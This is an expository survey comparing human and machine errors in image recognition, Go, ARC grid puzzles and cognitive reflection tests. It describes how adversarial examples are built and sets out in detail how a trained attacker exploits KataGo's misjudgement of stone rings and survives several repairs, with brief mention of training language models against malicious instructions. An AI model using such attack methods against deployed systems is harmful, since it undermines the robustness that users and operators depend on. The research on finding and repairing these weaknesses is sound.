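Imagen set a record for agreement with people, but Jaini and colleagues found that people still agreed with one another substantially more. It is unclear whether generating pictures explains Imagen's result. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and does not generate pictures, scored higher than two of the three generators. The researchers acknowledge that the programs also differ in size, training data and the part that reads the text. Klein and colleagues' warning also gives reason not to read much into the difference between 0.31 and 0.28.

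Imagen and Stable Diffusion learn by removing noise from pictures, which might teach them to ignore fine texture and rely more on shape. In the paper's most informative experiment, Jaini and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on pictures with the same kind of noise. When they also added noise to the test pictures, its shape bias rose from 21 to 78 per cent, but its κ with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18. Without noise in the test, its shape bias was 57 per cent and κ was 0.24. So a network can acquire the human preference for shape without making many more of the mistakes that people make. All three generators were also considerably worse than people at recognising rotated pictures.

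### Grading distortions by difficulty

These averages mix easy and impossible pictures. A blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.2 have no common scale, and if a picture is so degraded that people are guessing, they cannot agree with a network or with each other. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, a study from March 2026, put the distortions on a common scale by measuring how much harder they make the task for people. For a group of pictures with accuracy *a*, they take *l* = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) and then calculate

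Δ = (mean *l* on distorted pictures − mean *l* on clean pictures) / (standard deviation of *l* on clean pictures)

The more negative Δ is, the harder people find the distortion. Xu and colleagues measured Δ for 14 types of distortion at various strengths, a total of 65 conditions, with four people per condition. The scores fell into four groups: almost normal, moderately hard, very hard and hopeless. The researchers excluded the hopeless group, in which people did no better than chance, from their comparison of people with machines.

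The 31 models tested came from three families. Thirteen were convolutional networks. Another nine were mostly vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. The remaining nine were vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together and included several versions of CLIP. People agreed more with each other than with almost all of the models about which distorted pictures were hard to name.

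On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were usually more accurate on clean ones. On very hard pictures, the transformers erred more like people, and the convolutional networks' agreement with people fell to nearly zero under heavy blur and noise. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. Xu and colleagues suggest that language may lead these models to confuse the same things people do. If so, they inherit some of the likeness from the people who wrote the text they learned from.

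Error consistency doesn't take into account what the wrong answer was, so the researchers also measured how often two observers who both misnamed a picture gave it the same wrong name. On moderately hard pictures, several models agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. Some distortions seem to make a picture look like a particular other object, and they mislead both people and models. This agreement on wrong names is the study's best evidence for shared shortcomings, but it covers only the pictures that both got wrong.

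None of the 31 models was a general-purpose chatbot that accepts pictures, so newer systems might do better. The human answers came from an existing collection.

### Changes too small to notice

Adversarial examples look like the clearest case of a machine-specific flaw. These are pictures altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer, such as calling a school bus an ostrich. The panda that a network labelled a gibbon, one of Watson's examples of brittleness, was also an adversarial example. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and changing one of them slightly makes no visible difference. But backpropagation can calculate, for all the numbers at once, which direction of change makes the correct label less likely. Many tiny changes in those directions can together change the network's output a lot.

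An attacker makes these changes using one network's connections, but they often mislead other networks as well. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether they also affect people. The researchers could not run backpropagation on a human brain, so they made changes that misled many different networks, and matched the networks' first stage of processing to that of human vision. The altered pictures influenced the answers of people who had limited time.

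This result supports the claim that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, so the flaw is not entirely specific to machines. It doesn't show that people are as easy to fool as networks. Elsayed and colleagues used changes that transfer strongly between networks, and a change that works on only one network may have no effect on people. Influencing people's hurried answers is also a weaker effect than making them see a bus as an ostrich.

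The time limit could matter here as it does for anchoring. A longer look might let people correct a first impression that a network cannot revise. But extra processing does not necessarily make a network more humanlike, as the loops in CORnet-S showed.

Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare altered images and found that the changes swayed their choices too. This is further evidence that people and networks are sensitive to the same changes. But a comparison can reveal a slight leaning even in someone who would name both pictures correctly, so the result doesn't show that people and networks make the same mistakes.

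### Is the training data responsible?

A defender of the argument could accept all these differences and attribute them to experience. The networks in the first studies learned from still photographs, whereas people spend years looking at moving things that they can pick up and turn round. Two learners with the same method but different data should make different errors.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested part of this objection in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, with labels from three human annotators for each picture. They trained 13 kinds of classifier on 40,000 pictures with these labels and tested them on 10,000 others. The annotators were right about 82 per cent of the time, and the classifiers trained on their labels were right 85 to 90 per cent of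 the time.

To find out whether the machines erred alike only because they had the same teacher, the researchers trained each one on the labels of a single annotator. They then took a sample of pictures in which half the answers were right and half were wrong, and compared classifiers by the formula

match = (P(A right | B right) + P(A wrong | B wrong)) / 2

Two classifiers with unrelated mistakes would score 0.5. Machines scored 0.59 to 1.0 when compared with other machines, but only 0.46 to 0.49 when compared with people. Machines still resembled each other more than they resembled people when Liu and colleagues retrained them with a random choice of three backbones, the main part of the network that processes the picture. Different labels and network designs therefore did not remove the difference between people and machines.

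Labels did seem to have some effect. Agreement between two training runs of the simplest method was only 0.61, while several pairs of different methods had agreement above 0.9, probably because those pairs had learned from the same annotator's labels.

The low match between people and machines is weaker evidence than it looks, because the annotators hardly agreed about which pictures were hard. If three people are each right 82 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of them will be right on about 91 per cent of pictures. A majority vote of the three annotators was right on 91 per cent. Many of their errors may have been careless slips, which no machine could be expected to share. In the Geirhos experiments, people's errors overlapped, so the comparison with machines was more meaningful.

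Liu and colleagues also found that pictures people were slow to label were harder for machines too, but a machine's confidence was a poor predictor of how well people would do. When machines were unsure, people were more accurate. Replacing a machine's least confident answers with those of one annotator raised the accuracy of the simplest method from 85 to 90 per cent. Using the best available second machine instead raised it to only 87 per cent.

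Changing the pictures rather than the labels can greatly affect accuracy. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that huge collections of web images already contain the blur and noise used in older tests, so a network trained on them may do well on those tests because it has seen such pictures before. They designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur online, including bent vertical lines and mosaics made of other pictures. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in total. The best models matched or outperformed the best people.

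But more data doesn't necessarily make a network's mistakes more like people's. The most accurate network in Jaini and colleagues' tests was a version of ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer trained on four billion images. It got 84 per cent of the altered pictures right, but its κ with people was 0.20, no better than the 0.21 of a ResNet-50 that got 56 per cent right. Its high accuracy may have lowered its κ, since the measure penalises a difference in accuracy between the network and people. Two less accurate versions of ViT-22B had κ values of 0.26 and 0.28.

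None of this rules out the objection about experience, because four billion images from the web still differ from what a child sees while growing up. A better test would be to train a network on roughly what a person sees. Researchers have trained a self-supervised network on video of what infants see, and Geirhos and colleagues mention that it recognised objects well on some small data sets. But that result measures only how many pictures the network gets right, so it doesn't show which ones it gets wrong.

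## Go programs that learned without human games

Image classifiers usually learn from labels that people wrote, so some of their mistakes could come from people. Programs that play the board game Go offer a cleaner test, because they can learn without any human examples. If such a program learns a mistake from its own games, it can't have inherited that mistake from people, so the mistake is either a limit that every learner shares or a fault specific to the machine.

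In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human champions, learned partly from human games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from scratch by playing against itself, which is faster than starting from the games of human masters. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, learns in much the same way.

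### Learning by self-play

The program has a neural network that produces two things for any position: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of the chance of winning. Both are useless at first. They improve through a loop:

1. Before each move in a game against itself, the program runs a tree search. It tries out continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to.
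2. It then plays a move, favouring those that the search examined most.
3. After the game, training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its winning estimates closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network guides the search in later games.

The search looks further ahead than the network, so the network has something better than itself to imitate. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the rule for deciding where to look. On its own turns, the program examines the move with the highest value of

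V + α·P·√N / (1 + n)

Here *V* is the average winning estimate for the positions already examined after a move, and *P* is the probability the network gave that move. *N* is the number of visits the search has made beyond the current position, *n* is how many of those went to that move, and α sets how much the search explores. Each visit adds one position to the search.

If α is 1, the network gives one move a probability of 0.9 and another 0.001, and the search initially rates the second move 0.1 lower, then the search will make more than 10,000 visits before trying the second move once. So search can correct the network's mistakes, but which moves it examines depends on the network.

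Wu programmed some human knowledge of Go into KataGo, such as a detector for ladders (chains of forced moves that beginners learn early), and added a collection of complicated openings. But the network learned to evaluate positions mainly from self-play, and the version that Wang and colleagues studied had trained on about 57 million games.

People usually plan a game through subgoals, such as rescuing a group or securing a corner. Griffiths notes that Go experts have found new AI systems' play alien because they could not identify the goals behind particular moves. He explains that the systems choose moves for a small expected advantage many steps later, not to reach a subgoal. This difference counts against the premise that machines use the human method. It also makes the programs hard to supervise, since a move with no obvious purpose could be either very good or a serious mistake.

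### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. The program started from a random network and learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to stronger ones as it improved, and then gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

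Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing was safe, and trained another attacker. It found a different weakness after about a million games, using 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The new attack also worked without the ban on passing:

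| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move. A move with ten million visits takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

Although the attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, it is a poor player. It reached only a novice's rank in more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a novice among the researchers beat it.

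KataGo's opponent wins by building a small group that looks dead and letting KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The opponent then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The researchers analysed one game in detail and thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found a move that saved the ring.

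Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. This barely affected the real state of the game but dramatically changed the evaluations of many versions of KataGo, which showed that the ring itself matters. Wu suspects that information travels round the ring inside the network without the network detecting when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. This explanation fits the experiment but remains a hypothesis.

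People can exploit the weakness too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on the server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several top programs, so the weakness doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find.

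### Average play and worst-case play

In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a real program practises only those that come up when it plays itself. Rings are rare in normal play, so mistakes about them have little effect on training.

Self-play mainly reduces how much a Go program's mistakes lower its chance of winning, averaged over the positions that occur in self-play. A large mistake in a rare position adds little to this average, but an opponent who can reliably reach that position can exploit it.

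If a program misplays every ring, but rings decide only one self-play game in 100,000, learning to handle them would raise its win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. Against an opponent who can produce a ring in every game, the same program would lose every game. A program that is superhuman on average is therefore not necessarily superhuman in the worst case.

A Go program can lose some protection against attacks as it gets better on average. Partway through its training, an attacker that consistently beat later versions of KataGo began to lose more often to an early, weak version. Wang and colleagues think this is because the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its group. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes something similar in human beginners, who often rush to capture stones that are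 already doomed. This wastes moves, but it stops an opponent from using those stones later. Beginners lose that protection once they learn that the capture is unnecessary.

More search helps KataGo, but only up to a point. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But an attacker trained against KataGo with more search learned to set up captures further in advance. Against 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. As in chess, each extra move of depth multiplies the search required. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

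### Three attempts at repair

After learning of the attack, Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training. He chose them by hand, and from December 2022 they were the starting points for 0.08 per cent of its self-play games, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker almost stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that attack as well, but another attacker won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 version.

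Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't involve rings. KataGo would give away two stones when it needed to capture one back, even though the rule against repeating a position forbade the recapture. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. After Wu trained KataGo on examples of the attack, the same attacker lost all 200 test games.

For their second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final defender usually beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker could still beat it. A new attacker that had never met the earlier defenders won 81 per cent of games when the final defender used 512 search visits, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. The training had provided some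 protection, but mainly when combined with more search.

The third repair changed the network. Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network might have learned to judge groups by a local method that fails on larger ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimated that it reached top human level with 32,768 visits, but it also misjudged rings.

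The table shows how the three repairs performed against attackers retrained to beat them, with the defender using 65,536 visits. The last column gives the attacker's training computation as a share of the defender's.

| Repair | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen positions, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

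The transformer result is weaker evidence that an attack can succeed with little computation, because the attacker's total training used more than four times as much as the defender's. However, most of that went into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting the attack to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer.

Because the flaw remained after a change of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program whose only opponent is itself may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings. They did not test this by training a program in another way, and they leave open that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which could find and remove such weaknesses.

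Two papers offer some evidence of how far the result extends beyond Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that programs trained by self-play on small poker games and other tasks were vulnerable to an attacker that removed legal moves at important decisions, and that more training did not fix this. The comparison with Go is loose, because no Go player has that power and a person would also play worse without their best moves. More encouragingly, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models trained against an attacker that kept learning got steadily better at resisting malicious instructions in tests kept out of training. But passing a fixed test is easier than resisting a new attacker trained against the finished system, and the Go repairs failed against new attackers.

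### A shared limit or a machine-specific flaw?

On one reading, KataGo is just an example of how every learner is weak outside its experience. A person who had only ever played against a twin with the same habits would have blind spots too. No human champion has faced a comparable test, because nobody can play a million games against a champion who learns nothing from them, or check the champion's first reaction to any position. Professionals and enthusiasts had also used KataGo for years to play against and to analyse games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness.

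Tseng and colleagues propose a fairer comparison. An observer who knows everything picks the points in a game where a person of ordinary skill, without the benefit of hindsight, takes over from the program. If that person would consistently and intentionally do much better than the program, the program is not "human-robust". None of the repaired programs met this standard. An amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time. When the attack is on a ring, the amateur can usually save it by capturing the small group inside before the ring itself is lost.

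A lack of experience alone can't easily explain this. Rings are rare in human games too, yet amateurs can handle them. And if KataGo had only lacked experience, training on rings should have fixed the problem, but the repaired programs learned to handle the rings they had practised on and still lost to rings of a different size or with different stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say that people barely notice these differences and find the variants about equally easy to defend against.

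Both readings therefore seem partly right. The shared limit helps explain how the mistake arose, because KataGo had seen few rings and had to generalise from other positions. But it generalised differently from people, and continued to do so after seeing many examples, so this particular mistake is specific to machines. The experiments can't rule out comparable blind spots in people, because they tested people only on weaknesses that researchers had found by attacking machines.

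## Reasoning puzzles: wrong rules found by people and by models

Researchers can show that KataGo misjudges rings, but they can only guess at the rule it follows when it does. In some puzzles, it is easier to infer the rule behind a wrong answer. The AI researcher François Chollet published a collection of such puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic ideas that people already have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

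In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the other shapes blue. In the first two of the three example pairs, the least common shape is also the rightmost one, so "colour the rightmost shape red" works equally well. That rule fails in the third pair, yet the most common wrong answer to the puzzle is the one it would give.

The third pair stays on the screen while people work, so they have enough data to choose between the two rules, unlike the learner in the lamp example.

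### From a wrong answer to a rule

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) look for the rules behind thousands of wrong answers. They start with a correct program for each puzzle, written in a small programming language with 160 functions for operations such as rotating a grid or picking out objects. They show a language model the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong answer, and ask it to change a few lines so that the program gives that answer. The model makes 15 attempts, with a limit of two, four or eight changed lines. The researchers run every edited program and keep those that reproduce the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in grids of ten cells or more. In the puzzle above, the edited program selects the rightmost shape instead of the least common one.

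Running the program proves that the rule leads to the answer, but not that anybody used it. The researchers checked the method on 148 wrong answers they had produced by altering correct programs. When they allowed three edits, the method found a matching program for all but one answer, but it was the program they had actually used in only about two-thirds of cases. The other programs produced the same answer in a different way.

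The human answers come from an earlier study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,729 people online and gave most of them five puzzles each, out of 800. People had three attempts at each puzzle and were told after each attempt only whether it was right. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person, so nearly all are within human reach. Before looking for rules, the 2026 team discarded 18 per cent of the wrong answers as trivial. These were blank grids, copies of a grid already on the screen, and answers with only one or two wrong cells, which were probably slips of the mouse. That left 7,402 wrong answers.

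The researchers tested two reasoning models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model attempted the 400 puzzles in the easier half, known as the training set, ten times. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-120B at its low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort.

### What the wrong rules have in common

The table gives the results for the training set. The last three columns cover only the wrong answers that the method could reproduce.

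| | Correct answers | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening (points) | Rule fits some examples | Rule fits all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.4% | 13.9 | 22.1% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 | 33.0% | 6.7% |
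| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 | 33.6% | 7.3% |

The method reproduced roughly half of people's wrong answers and roughly half of the models'. The researchers also tried every possible single-line change to the correct programs, more than 16 million in all, and reproduced only 26 per cent of people's wrong answers. Many wrong rules are therefore close to the right one but differ from it by more than one line.

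"Extra shortening" measures how much simpler the wrong rules are. The method tends to shorten programs whatever the answer, because an edit can replace a line and make others unnecessary but can never add one. LeGris and colleagues therefore ran it on right answers as well. The programs for people's wrong answers were 19.1 per cent shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2 per cent for right answers, so the extra shortening was 13.9 percentage points. In one puzzle, the solver must give the contents of a frame, turned or reflected in whichever of eight ways matches the cells around it. Some people seem to have used the same reflection every time, which makes 14 lines of the correct program unnecessary. People also simplified more when the right rule was longer. The predicted shortening is 5.8 per cent for a seven-line program and 15.7 per cent for a 28-line one.

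The correction removes the bias towards short programs among the answers that the method can reproduce, but it doesn't cover the other half. Rules more elaborate than the right one usually fall in that half, so people and models may oversimplify less often than these figures suggest.

The most common error for both people and models was using the wrong feature, such as choosing the red shape by its position instead of its rarity. This accounted for 45 per cent of people's reproduced errors, while leaving out steps accounted for 12 per cent and applying the wrong operation to the right part of the grid for 11 per cent. On a smaller set of 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models sometimes got wrong, using the wrong feature accounted for 43 per cent of errors by GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 64 per cent of those by Qwen3.5-27B. These shares are approximate because a language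 model sorted the errors, and the full procedure chose the right category for about three-quarters of the 148 known errors.

### Less effort, simpler rules

The comparison is fairer on the 56 shared puzzles, because otherwise a weak model adds errors on easy puzzles that a strong one always solves. On the shared puzzles, the programs for GPT-OSS-120B's errors were 29.3 per cent shorter than the baseline at low effort, 23.3 per cent at medium and 18.6 per cent at high. The programs for Qwen3.5-27B's errors were 11.9 per cent shorter. GPT-OSS-120B has the same network and training at all three effort settings, so the difference between them is good evidence that limited computation leads to simpler rules.

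People and models seem to share this limit. There are far fewer short rules than long ones, so a solver that starts with simple rules and runs out of time will tend to end up with a short one, whatever its method. This supports the conclusion that machines share human shortcomings, but not the premise that they share the human method. Both models could also have partly inherited the similarity, since they learned from human text.

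At low effort, GPT-OSS-120B also copied the test grid unchanged in 12 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with under 2 per cent at high effort. People did so in about 8 per cent of theirs. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) took such answers from people on similar puzzles as a sign that they had given up. A copied grid alone does not show whether a model produced it for a comparable reason.

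### Good enough, or simply wrong?

LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models are satisficing, which is Herbert Simon's term for accepting an answer that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A satisficer stops once an answer reaches some threshold, whereas a resource-rational thinker keeps weighing whether the next step is worth the time and effort. Somebody is satisficing if they check "rightmost" against two examples, find that it works and start colouring.

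The oversimplified rules are consistent with this account, and so is people's tendency to write rules that fit the early examples. Among human rules that fitted some examples but not all, 36 per cent fitted only the first example or examples on the screen, and 16 per cent fitted only the last example or examples. Solvers would have reason to favour the early examples if they checked them in order and stopped too soon, but not if they weighed them all together.

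But LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles' designers may have put simpler examples first. If so, a rule that leaves out a later complication would fit the early examples anyway. The models' results don't settle the question. GPT-OSS-120B favoured the first examples at every effort setting across the whole training set, but only at high effort on the 56 shared puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B showed no clear preference.

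A bigger difficulty is that about 77 per cent of people's reproduced errors came from rules that fitted none of the examples. It is hard to see how such a rule could have passed a check against even one of them. Part of the explanation may be that a rule counts as fitting an example only if it gets essentially the whole grid right. In another puzzle, the solver has to make four copies of a grid and rotate each a quarter turn further than the last. Some people made four copies without rotating them. They had understood much of the rule, but their version would not fit any example where the rotations made a difference. In other cases, the person may have used a rule that the method didn't find.

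Lower effort produced fewer rules that fitted only some of the examples, because more of the rules fitted none. This is also some evidence against the idea that models go wrong mainly by stopping early. If they were checking too few examples, lower effort should have produced more partly successful rules. Perhaps a model needs a fair amount of computation to find even one of these. On this measure, people fell between GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high effort, as they did in accuracy.

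Timing gives a further reason for doubt. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) used the same human data and compared attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones. In contrast, six reasoning models wrote about a quarter more reasoning when they got the answer wrong than when they got it right. The failed reasoning also contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "actually", even when compared at the same length.

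Human failures may be short because some people settle for the first plausible rule or lose interest. Long failures by models are harder to explain this way, though a solver can also accept a poor rule after a long search that found nothing better. People's failed attempts also varied in length. The fastest quarter involved a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter 79, so some people worked hard and still got it wrong. Wang had only one answer from each model to each puzzle, so the comparison is partly between different models. Even so, the comparison counts against assuming that people and models decide when to stop in the same way.

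Changing a model's effort setting doesn't seem to bring it closer to people in this respect. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), which covers GPT-OSS-120B on six other reasoning tasks, reports that the setting doesn't affect how closely the model's reasoning costs track human ones.

The puzzles give some support to the idea that both people and models satisfice, but they don't establish a common mechanism. An edited program represents only the rule a solver ended up with, and two solvers can reach the same rule by quite different searches.

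### Different puzzles, similar mistakes

People and models mostly fail on different puzzles. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 training puzzles by how often each kind of solver got them right, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order of difficulty, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.30 to 0.34 between people and the models, and 0.49 to 0.82 among the four versions of the models. Some of the agreement among the models is unsurprising, because three of the four are the same network. Only about twelve people attempted each puzzle, which makes the human ranking noisy and lowers its correlation with any other ranking. But the result resembles the one for image recognition, where error consistency was higher among networks than between networks and people.

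When a person and a model both fail a puzzle, their wrong rules can be hard to tell apart. The researchers trained classifiers to guess from the edits alone whether an error was human. Given one human and one machine error on the same puzzle, the classifiers picked out the human one 65 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 74 to 77 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, and 57 to 63 per cent for the two strongest versions, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, which is not reliably better than guessing.

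These results do not establish that models' errors become more human-like as the models improve. The strongest versions made fewer errors, so the classifiers had only about 200 examples from each to learn from, compared with 991 from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. The classifiers also used only a count of which functions had changed. There were still some differences between human and model errors. Edits that inserted arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in about 5 per cent of human errors and 10 to 16 per cent of the models'. People more often skipped a single step of drawing or recolouring.

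The results suggest that models' mistakes have become more orderly. Moskvichev and colleagues found that human errors on their puzzles were often careless slips or near misses, while GPT-4's were harder to interpret. LeGris and colleagues themselves concluded in 2024 that people and the language models of the time made substantially different errors. But the 2026 study covers only two models, both open, and the language models that proposed and classified the edits were all from Google's Gemini family. A human mistake that Gemini wouldn't come up with is more likely to be among the half that the method failed to reproduce.

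### The same answer from a different rule

The most capable models now score close to the maximum on this first version of ARC, so they make few errors to compare, but researchers can still examine the rules behind their correct answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with 480 simpler puzzles in the same format. They had three reasoning models state the rule along with each answer, and compared these rules with ones that people had written.

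OpenAI's o3 got 76 per cent of the puzzles right and people got 73 per cent. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that relied on something the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by looking for the values that occurred least often and taking the second smallest, but those values were code numbers that the designers had assigned to the colours arbitrarily.

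The format may partly explain this difference. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, while people saw coloured pictures and could hardly have sorted the colours by their codes. Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would take the same shortcuts. The human data are also limited, because about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. When the models received pictures instead, o3's accuracy fell to 29 per cent, even with programming tools. It stated the intended rule in 40 per cent of cases, so it sometimes found the right rule but failed to apply it.

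## Language models on tests of human judgement

On the grid puzzles, o3 and other reasoning models sometimes reached the right answer through the wrong rule. On verbal tests of judgement, a model can also get the right answer from memory. Psychologists have used the best-known tests for decades, and textbooks and websites print the questions alongside the usual wrong answers and explanations of why they are wrong. All of this was probably in a language model's pretraining data. A model that makes the usual mistake may therefore be reasoning as people do or just continuing familiar text, and a model that avoids it may have worked out the answer or recalled it.

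### Three tests and their traps

The cognitive reflection test consists of three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. The best-known one asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake after 47 days, but people are tempted to say 24. Many psychologists explain such errors with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (system 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (system 2).

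Syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, set a different trap. Compare these two:

- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.
- All flowers need water. Dogs need water. Therefore dogs are flowers.

Both arguments have the same form, and both are invalid because things other than flowers can need water. People accept the first more readily because they already believe its conclusion. They also tend to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales can walk."

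In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant chooses one of three doors. A car is behind one and goats are behind the other two. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car with probability 2/3, because the first choice is wrong in two games out of three, and in those games the car is behind the remaining door. People usually think that switching makes no difference, since two doors are left.

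### Human errors that appeared and then disappeared

One of the first studies, Binz and Schulz's *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), treated GPT-3 as a participant in a psychology experiment. GPT-3 made several human-like errors, though it did as well as people or better on some tasks. Small changes in wording could make its performance much worse. The study used the original cognitive reflection questions, which were probably in GPT-3's training data.

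In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) avoided this by writing 50 new versions of each of the three problems. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but the tempting answer is $160. They tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The table includes GPT-3-davinci-003, the last version of GPT-3 before ChatGPT.

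| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models rarely made the human-like errors that the questions were designed to provoke, because they didn't understand the questions well enough. GPT-1 answered one question with "a lot". Two small versions of GPT-3, babbage and curie, were right 15 per cent of the time, but almost all their correct answers were to problems where repeating the most frequent number happens to work. Human-like errors became common only as the models grew larger, and GPT-3-davinci-003 made them more often than people did.

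A model that only reproduced the mix of answers people give would not have fallen into the traps more often than they do. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that GPT-3-davinci-003 did so because it answered immediately, whereas people can stop and think. When the researchers told it to use algebra, the share of tempting answers fell from 80 to 29 per cent. But the share of correct answers rose only to 28 per cent, because the model often set up or solved the equations badly.

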